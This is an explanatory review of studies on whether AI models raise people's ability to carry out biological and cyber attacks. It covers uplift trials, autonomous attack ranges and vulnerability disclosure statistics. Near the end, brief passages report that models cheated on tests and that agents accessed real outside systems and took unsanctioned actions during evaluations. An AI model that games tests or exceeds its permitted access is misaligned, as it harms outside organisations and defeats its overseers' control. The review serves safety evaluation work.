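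No human trial of Google's Gemini 4 in biology appears to be public. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse under a single heading. Its 2026 revision added an earlier warning stage, the Tracked Capability Level. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company starts to assess and reduce a risk at this stage, before the model reaches a critical level. "High", "near the threshold" and "tracked" therefore belong to three different scales.

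Vaccaro and colleagues blame incompatible tasks, scoring and reporting, as well as small samples and missing control groups. Another problem is that Anthropic defines uplift relative to the tools of 2023, but a control group searching the internet in 2026 can find much that was not there in 2023. Developers also define "expert" differently. Anthropic calls its five planning teams for Mythos 5 "non-expert", although each included a biologist with a doctorate, whereas OpenAI counted such people as experts in 2024.

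Comparing results within one company is also risky, because the same label can mean different things for different models. One test measures whether models can design DNA that escapes the checks of companies that make it to order. Anthropic's "high concern" level on this test required success with at least one pathogen for Mythos 5, but with all ten for Mythos 5.1. The STREAM standard for reporting such tests should help, but *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that the standard's first version focuses on benchmarks, so it does less for trials with people.

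### Experts at the bench

As of December 2026, no public study appears to have compared trained biologists with and without AI on physical laboratory work. The trials in the system cards end with a written plan. Anthropic acknowledges it could not test whether the biological designs from its evaluations of Mythos 5 would work. The company is supporting longer studies of laboratory skill and tacit knowledge.

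Such a trial would be harder to run than one with novices, because experts differ so much. One may have 20 years in virology and another three, and a small trial might by chance put most of the experienced people in one group. A crossover design avoids this by comparing each person's results with and without AI. Each person does two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and half of them start with AI.

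The trial would also have to measure how long the work takes. An expert who can finish a task without help gains nothing on a pass-or-fail score, even if AI cuts the work from three months to one. There is very little published evidence on time saved. The graders of the first rice exercise estimated that its strategies, on which the teams spent 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. That estimate is an opinion, and it covers only planning on paper, not the months of experiments that would follow.

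## Less skilled people attempting cyberattack exercises with AI

Researchers can test cyberattacks more realistically than biological attacks because volunteers can carry out every step on machines built for the purpose, whereas biological studies have to stop at a written plan or use a harmless virus. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind. RAND ran it for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which wanted to know how much AI helps people well below the level of an expert hacker.

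Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted exercises that included three complete simulated attacks, each divided into a series of questions. The exercises covered work on networks, attacks on operating systems, and finding and using vulnerabilities, which are software flaws an attacker can exploit. Some participants were novices. Others, whom RAND calls technical participants, knew computers fairly well, and some of them had a background in cybersecurity. Half of the participants had no AI, and the other half used chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours for the work.

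### Few completed attacks

Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues say their estimates for completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant.

The result for the harder attacks is the more reliable of the two. Almost nobody with AI finished those exercises, so AI can't have raised the completion rate by more than a few points, whatever happened in the control group. The trial is therefore good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not make less skilled people generally able to carry out those attacks in a day.

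The result for the easiest attack is much less certain. A gain of 18 points is large, about one extra success for every five or six novices, but the trial was too small to measure it precisely. If 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, and AI raised completion from 20% to 38%, the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 38.

The gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it may reflect "skill-levelling", a pattern found in other research where AI helps the weakest performers most. But with 39 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on that 13-point gap would be almost 30 points either way. The gap could also arise because people who can mostly finish an easy exercise unaided have little room to improve, even if AI would help them as much as it helps novices on a harder one.

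A similar pattern appeared in NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking competition on the platform of Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training. It had 120 active teams that used AI agents under human oversight and 958 that competed without them. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, about 73% of the AI teams solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of the human-only teams, and the AI teams' advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. Among the top 5%, Hack The Box puts the AI teams' solve rate at 1.69 times that of the human-only teams.

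However, teams chose whether to enter with AI, so the contest was not a randomized trial. A team that sets up an agent is probably more committed than the average team that signs up, and more than half of the human-only teams solved nothing. Casual entrants could therefore account for much of the gap between the lowest-scoring teams with and without AI. At the top, 5% of the AI teams is only six teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, so it could not have scored higher, and the best AI team solved 32.

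RAND also measured speed. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both are hard to interpret because AI may change who finishes. Suppose two of ten novices finish without AI, in four hours each. With AI, those two finish in one hour each, and two others who would have failed without it finish in three hours each. The average time falls from four hours to two, so AI seems to have doubled people's speed, although it made the original two four times as fast.

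Some researchers combine success and speed in one number. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) describes an earlier study by Basque and colleagues, in which 48 people worked with a language model on reverse engineering, which means finding out how a program works from its finished form. The researchers divided each person's score by the time taken. This measure gives credit for partial answers, but a careful person and a hasty one can get the same number.

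### Getting started and carrying on

Each attack was a series of questions, so Aguirre and colleagues could see where AI helped. Novices gained most on the first questions. The researchers call this *onboarding* uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. *Execution* uplift would instead improve performance on every task.

The difference affects who might become an attacker. In a hypothetical attack with four steps, a novice has a 30% chance of getting through the first step and a technical person has a 95% chance. Both have a 70% chance at each of the other three. The table shows how often each would complete all four steps.

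| | Novice | Technical person |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10% | 33% |
| AI raises the novice's chance at the first step to 80% | 27% | 33% |
| AI raises both people's chances at each later step to 80% | 15% | 49% |

Onboarding uplift mostly increases the number of people who could carry out an attack, while execution uplift mostly makes people who already could more successful. If the pattern RAND observed is real, the chatbots of 2025 were more likely to add amateur attackers than to make competent criminals much more dangerous.

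Based on this reading, RAND advises AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers while they continue to develop advanced cyber capabilities. It advises companies to keep fixing known vulnerabilities and to expect more persistent attackers. The advice to developers will be hard to follow, because a beginner who wants to attack a system and one who wants a job protecting it start with the same basic questions. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*, which uses data from a competition platform, lists "faster onboarding, and broader participation" among the encouraging effects of AI.

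As in the biology laboratory trial, the steps may not be independent. If AI helps weaker participants get through the first steps, they lower the AI group's average on later steps, which can hide a real benefit in execution. The trial also provides little evidence about whether AI helps with the final stages, because so few people finished the harder attacks.

The motivational part of onboarding may also matter less for committed criminals. A volunteer who gets stuck can quit without losing anything, and may keep going only because a chatbot suggests what to try next. Someone who expects to make money from a break-in has another reason to persist. Encouragement probably matters most for people who are just curious, such as a teenager who would otherwise have given up after one evening.

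In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how beginners get started. They followed 41 people, mostly undergraduates, through a 24-hour contest on a university campus. Everyone could use an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude models, so there was no control group, but the researchers recorded what people asked it.

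One participant with no experience in any area of security kept asking the assistant to explain unfamiliar ideas and used the answers in the next request. This person solved several challenges and came second among the entrants with no experience, but said afterwards that their greatest limitation had been not knowing what to ask. Some of the lowest-scoring teams instead gave the assistant the same whole challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer. This worked about 13% of the time. Overall, inexperienced AI users succeeded in 27% of their attempts and experienced AI users in 62%.

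Tang and colleagues conclude that skill with AI can partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. They report that 64% of participants with little security knowledge but a lot of AI experience reached intermediate or high scores. However, their breakdown of the participants seems to include only three such people, and 64% of three is not a whole number. The conclusion is plausible, but it needs better numbers to support it.

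### What refusals do to the measurement

Half of the people with AI in RAND's trial had a model refuse to answer at some point. Of those, 40%, or about one in five of the whole AI group, had to follow up three or more times, which slowed them down.

RAND's trial measured commercial products together with their safeguards, whereas Active Site's laboratory trial gave novices models without the usual safety classifiers. RAND's approach is right for finding out what an ordinary customer could do with the chatbots on sale in 2025. It is less informative about what would happen if the safeguards failed or an equally capable model were available without them.

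AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Safeguards do little on open-weight models, so a developer that relies on refusals can keep uplift low for less than a year at any given level of ability.

The trial can't show how much higher uplift would have been without refusals. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who did not would be misleading, in the same way as comparing heavy and light users in the laboratory trial, because people who get further into an attack ask about more sensitive matters and so meet more refusals. To isolate the effect, the researchers would have had to randomly assign a third group to the same models without refusals.

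Refusals are probably not the main reason people failed at the harder attacks. Half of the AI group got no refusals, and nearly everyone in that half must have failed too, although some may have got stuck before asking for anything a model would refuse. On the easiest attack, where more people were close to finishing, losing an hour to rephrasing refused requests could have mattered more.

Refusals also affect some users more than others. In the campus contest, 91% of the errors that Tang and colleagues attributed to safety restrictions occurred in the conversations of people with little AI experience, who made up just over half of the participants. One of them asked directly for a target's social security number. Autonomous agents working on the same challenges did not have this problem. A trial of inexperienced people using chatbots may therefore make safeguards look more effective than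 they would be against an experienced user or someone with an agent.

### From chatbots to agents

The chatbots in RAND's trial were already old when the results came out on 28 May 2026. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cybersecurity task that leading models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, that length would grow about tenfold between August 2025 and December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that later models improved even faster. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December 2026 two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's most difficult cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks.

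Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND showed that its result was already out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report giving the same exercises to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. They used Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both available in April 2026. The models solved every exercise, each in less than an hour, for under 20 dollars in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

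A novice using a chatbot has to understand each suggestion, carry it out and report the result, and can make a mistake at any step. An agent does all of this itself. The novice mostly just has to install the program, and Sperisen and colleagues point out that a chatbot can help with that too.

No novices took part and there was no control group, so this was not an uplift trial. The researchers knew that the exercises had solutions, and they were probably better than a beginner at telling a stalled program from a slow one. In at least one run, a model also used progress that a different model had already made on the same target. These limitations seem unlikely to overturn the main finding. The people running the agent contributed so little that a novice who could install it would probably have succeeded at most of the exercises, whereas almost no one in the trial succeeded at the harder ones.

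The campus contest supports this. The best autonomous agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 possible points, enough for second place, in about four hours of running time. It used one of the Claude models that the human competitors could consult through their assistant. Most teams therefore left much of the model's ability unused, as did novices who answered biology questions with AI.

No randomised trial of novices using agents for attack exercises seems to be public yet. The closest substitute is *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of one researcher with a background in systems engineering but no hacking experience. She used an unfamiliar agent framework on five competition challenges and solved four. The one she failed was also the hardest for the competitors in the comparison, only a quarter of whom had solved it. One motivated researcher with her background can't represent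 novices in general, but her result is consistent with RAND's.

Neither RAND's trial nor its follow-up included anyone defending the target. In a real network, someone may notice the intrusion and shut it down, and the defenders may have AI too. Sperisen and colleagues therefore want future tests to include active defenders, although these would cost more and the results would depend on the defenders' skill. The lack of defenders made attacks look easier than they are, but the eight-hour limit and the use of chatbots had the opposite effect.

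Real attackers also have more time and stronger motives than volunteers. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an unskilled attacker used two coding agents to breach 14 companies. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that it was seeing a "marked" increase in AI-assisted attacks as attackers delegate more of the work to machines. RAND's trial did not test this kind of delegation, so the small, uncertain gains it found are a poor guide to what an unskilled person can do with an agent today.

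## AI models tested on simulated cyberattacks without human help

As RAND's follow-up suggested, the user's skill matters much less when a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. It is then more useful to compare the model with a human specialist on success rate, time and cost.

Those figures need to be read together. Suppose a specialist charges 2,000 dollars per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten, while a model costs 85 dollars per attempt and succeeds three times in ten. Each success then costs an average of about 2,200 dollars from the specialist and 280 dollars from the model, or about an eighth as much. If the attempts are independent, the model also has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. But these calculations ignore the consequences of failure. In a real network, a failed attempt can alert the defenders, who may then close off the route that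 the next attempt would have used.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from two kinds of exercise. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a small, self-contained system. In cyber ranges, it has to link many steps into a complete attack.

The challenges have four levels of difficulty. The easiest need a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest, the expert level, usually need someone with at least ten years' experience. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases its historical comparisons on 70 challenges, only eight of which are expert-level, so scores at that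 level can depend on a few tasks.

The harder test was a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and ends in control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

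The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps each, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was clearly able to finish this attack, but its reliability is much less certain. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 11% to 60%.

The result also depends on how much computing the testers allow. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached their limit of 100 million tokens per run. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a similar pattern in seven earlier models. Each tenfold increase in computing let them complete about the same number of extra steps, with no sign of levelling off. A full run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about 85 dollars. An attacker who expects to steal a large sum can afford far more, so these scores probably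 understate what the models could do for a well-funded attacker.

A run of the same length cost about 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. But GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 only through step 11 and then stalled, and V4-Pro did worse. If runs almost never succeed, a successful attack could be expensive even when each run is cheap.

The Last Ones was an easy target. The model started with access to the network, which had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and it was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

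Failures on a range can also mislead. Mythos Preview did not complete the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network, so its failure was little evidence of how well it handles industrial equipment. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, up from three for the earlier version. The improvement on The Last Ones could easily be luck, since two equally good versions would still show a gap at least that large in the later one's favour almost one time in five. But the first completions of Cooling Tower also suggest that the later version is better, and they came without a new model release.

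### Months ahead of the trend

To use a software flaw, an attacker has to find it and then develop a working exploit. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats them separately and reaches a different conclusion about each.

For exploit development, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead, at a level the trend would have reached around November. The 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months, so the model was fairly clearly ahead of the trend, but by an uncertain amount. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

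The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the biology laboratory trial, argues instead that the latest models follow long-term trends rather than making a sudden jump. It cites SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark on which scores rose about as fast as researchers had forecast. But exploit development can speed up even while general programming skill improves at the predicted rate, so this example is weak evidence against Epoch AI's estimate.

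Early comparisons made GPT-5.5 look about as good as Mythos Preview, partly because some of them used an early internal version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

Many of the benchmarks were also close to *saturation*, as most multiple-choice tests of biological risk already were. If two models each solve 39 of the 40 problems on a test, their scores can't show whether one could solve far harder problems than the other. The highest achievable score can also be well below 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. In ExploitGym, a newer benchmark, models have to turn 898 known flaws into working exploits. Its creators estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow the required kind of exploit, so a score of 65% could be close to the maximum.

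The UK institute's own challenges have the same problem. AISI uses them to estimate a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. But the longest challenge takes an expert only about 12 hours, and just six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though the testers limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the allowance on the ranges. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI keeps the limit so that models can be compared, but this means the time horizons understate what the models can do.

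The human completion times in this comparison are also uncertain. The institute timed experts on a little over a third of the challenges and relied on estimates for the rest. It has few timings for the longest challenges, so the time saved by a model is least certain on the tasks where it would matter most.

### Better searching or more searching?

Epoch AI found no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to be useful. It instead counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations with access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's security programme. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

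Spending on the search jumped at the same time. Project Glasswing included up to 100 million dollars in credits for using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to the total. Because two possible causes changed together, the data can't separate their effects, a problem statisticians call *confounding*.

The number of flaws found equals the money spent on searching multiplied by the flaws found per dollar. If the organisations spent 3.6 times as much as before, the whole increase in May could have happened without any improvement in the models. If they only doubled their spending, they found about 1.8 times as many flaws per dollar. Either is possible, because we don't have figures for what they spent. However, people tend to find the easy flaws first, so doubling the budget would normally yield less than twice as many. That makes a better model somewhat more likely to be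 part of the explanation. The counts will probably grow, because some flaws enter the public record long after someone finds them.

Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the software project curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools had.

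Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview. That is plausible, but curl may have had so few serious flaws left that even a much better model would have found little. This would be another ceiling effect, in real software instead of a benchmark. Results from one unusually clean project therefore can't show how Mythos Preview compares with earlier models on code that has been checked less.

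AISLE, a security start-up, makes a similar argument with different evidence. It says that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to illustrate Mythos Preview's ability. However, recognising a flaw that someone has already found may be much easier than finding it in a large program. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, but said the model did not find entirely new kinds of flaw. Mozilla's assessment could reflect either a better model or a bigger search.

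Epoch AI's best guess is that Mythos Preview's advantage in this area lies mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious. That could matter a lot in practice. Suppose a person needs three hours to check each reported flaw. If one report in ten is real, every real flaw costs 30 hours of checking, but if half are real, it costs six. A security team could then deal with five times as many flaws even if the new model found exactly the same ones as the old. (Four false alarms out of five reports on curl sounds bad, but the maintainers remarked on how few there were.)

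### Scores by December 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare it with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for three sets of tasks. FrontierCyber uses real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench consists of long, multi-stage attacks, and the Atomic Challenges test narrower skills.

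| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 tasks | 15% | 38% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

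FrontierCyber is the most informative of these about real risk, because success meant breaking something people actually use. Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system, and Irregular is reporting them to the affected organisations. The difficulty labels are less reliable, because they are predictions and both models did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones.

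CyScenarioBench results can also be compared between companies, as Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI. Astra scored 59%, far more than Mythos Preview (29%) or its successor, Mythos 5 (37%). But the benchmark has only about ten scenarios.

Some of the benchmarks that had separated Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5 soon stopped being useful. Epoch AI still listed ExploitBench as unsaturated in June, but by September Astra had scored 100% on it, according to Howroyd (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra Security Implications*. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which is almost two-thirds of the maximum if no model can score more than about 65%. Raw scores also need to be checked for cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in one set of tests sometimes broke the rules.

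The most recent major result is from Zero Energy, a range that took the UK institute five months to design, build and secure. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weak path for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

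Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost of using the model | $429 | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost was $168, less than two hours' pay for a human specialist at $100 an hour. GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, cut both the time and the cost by more than 60%.

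Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. For GPT-6 Astra, counting only completed runs could also overstate the model's reliability if the unfinished runs were the ones going badly. Even a 74% success rate would be far above what Mythos Preview achieved on an easier network in April.

One model never solved Zero Energy and its successor solved it every time, so the test can't show how large the improvement was. Success rates on it are already almost no use for comparing better models, although time and cost can still distinguish them. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The testers have not yet published results on it for other companies' models, so it can't be used to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's.

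The range was also easier to attack than a well-protected real network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the institute's caveats, including missing recent software updates, some disabled Windows protections and a setup error that gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended. Unlike most organisations' networks, the range was small, had no real users and used no cloud services. The testers had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get these results. However, a larger budget, better supporting software or a human steering the model could improve them. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

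### Whether anyone is defending

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" in cybersecurity. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a model can earn this rating by finding and exploiting unknown flaws across hardened systems by itself, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The UK institute said its results support the rating. But Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

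The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy was carefully designed and had automated protection on its machines, but it had no human or AI responders. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra would have given a security team more than 15 hours to notice the attack, but the test did not measure whether a team would have noticed it.

Irregular's evasion results are weak evidence that defenders would make a difference. GPT-6 Astra improved on almost everything else but succeeded at evasion tasks about half the time, the same as its predecessor, and evasion should matter most when someone is watching. But the whole Atomic set has only 22 challenges, so the evasion score can't depend on many tasks. A model that avoids detection half the time is also already a serious problem for a defender who faces many attempts.

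There is little public evidence from experiments with active defenders. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes tests in which an automated defender changed the network's protections during an attack. The company says attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, with attacks completely prevented in several configurations. Published descriptions of what appear to be the same tests differ on whether 0–55% was the remaining success rate or the size of the reduction. Under the second reading, the defender sometimes made no difference. Alias Robotics promotes its own automated defence tools, so an independent test would be more convincing.

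In April, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to incidents. No result from such a range seems to be public yet. Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's index deals explicitly with defence, and it tests whether models can write rules for detecting attacks, not whether they can stop an attack in progress.

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also entered real systems during tests without their testers intending it, mostly by basic means, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic found three incidents, and later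 a fourth that the search had missed. The UK institute had deliberately given models internet access, and *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes unsanctioned actions by both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, added tighter internet controls and live monitoring, and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These incidents are good evidence of capability because the targets were real and nobody had planted a weakness for the models to find. They don't measure uplift. They also don't give a success rate, since most of the test runs gave a model no reason to attack an outside system.

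## Project Glasswing: software flaws found and flaws fixed

The skills that let a model break into a network can also help the people who maintain the software on it. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the public could not use, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The programme tests *defensive uplift*, meaning uplift for the people who protect systems. Anthropic publishes counts for most of the stages between suspecting a flaw and removing it, and the counts fall steeply across those stages. By November Claude had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws in open-source software, and Anthropic knew of 629 patches.

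### Who got the model

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and Nvidia, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations based in over 15 countries, many of them in sectors such as power, water and healthcare.

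Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a more indirect kind of access that the company added in August. Customers of certain security products can have Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't send the model their own requests, so they can't ask it for an exploit.

Partners search their own software and mostly keep the results to themselves. Separately, Anthropic scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain, and it publishes running totals. The two searches are easy to confuse. The Cloud Security Alliance treats the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by 22 May as part of the 10,000 or more serious flaws from the programme's first weeks. But the 10,000 were in partners' software, according to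 Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from that day, and only about 530 of the 1,596 were serious. ("Serious" here means the top two of four severity levels, high and critical.)

### From a suspected flaw to a repaired one

Claude first flags a *candidate*, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the *maintainers*, the people who look after the project. Some reports go to the maintainers without this check. The maintainers write a *patch*, a change that removes the flaw, and release it in a new version, which users must install to be protected.

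Anthropic (2026) gives the latest totals on its disclosure dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded several of the May totals.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked | 1,752 (rated serious by Claude) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (rated serious by Claude) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
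| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | no figure | no figure |

These totals go back to November 2025 and include flaws found by other Claude models, so they don't isolate the effect of Mythos Preview. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside check, so each stage's total isn't simply a subset of the one before. Many confirmed flaws were still unreported because nobody had had time to report them.

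The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they checked. They checked only 17% of all candidates, and Anthropic gives priority to the ones that look serious. If the rate held for the rest, Claude would have found about 35,800 real flaws. Only 6,009 have been confirmed, including some that had already been reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

Claude was less accurate about severity. It had rated all 1,752 candidates in the May column as serious, and reviewers agreed about 1,094 of them, or 62%. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings of the same flaws in September. Claude had rated 91.5% of them as serious, and the maintainers 51.3%. A maintainer who works through the reports in order of Claude's severity ratings could therefore spend a lot of time on minor problems.

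### One patch count, several patch rates

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted 202 fixed flaws among 26,153 candidates in September, or 0.8%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixed flaws in November. Both counts come from Anthropic's public *ledger*, which lists each flaw Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The dashboard's count of patches was about twice as high in September, at 421, and almost three times as high in November.

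| Share of | Number on 2 November | Using the dashboard's 629 patches | Using the ledger's 217 fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 37,966 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Confirmed flaws | 6,009 | 10.5% | 3.6% |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 12.4% | 4.3% |

All six rates in the table describe the same programme on the same day, yet the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. The share of reported flaws that have been fixed is the fairest measure of how maintainers are coping, because they can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. The share of all candidates that have been fixed shows how little of the search has led to repairs so far, but it counts thousands of unchecked candidates as unfixed flaws. The middle row is approximate because some of the patches were for flaws that went straight to maintainers without confirmation by an outside firm.

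By 22 May, maintainers had patched 0.4% of candidates and 6.1% of reported flaws. They had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws (14%), but only 22 of the other 1,066 reported flaws (about 2%), so they seem to have dealt with the worst problems first. The overall rate doesn't reflect this, which makes the repair effort look less useful than it was.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the dispute, explains that the count of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger. Part of the gap could be deliberate delay, because Anthropic usually waits about 45 days after a patch before it publishes the details. But the dashboard already showed 421 patches eight weeks earlier, so around 200 of the patches missing from the ledger must be older than 45 days. The ledger seems incomplete, and VulnCheck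 has good reason to complain that the two counts don't match.

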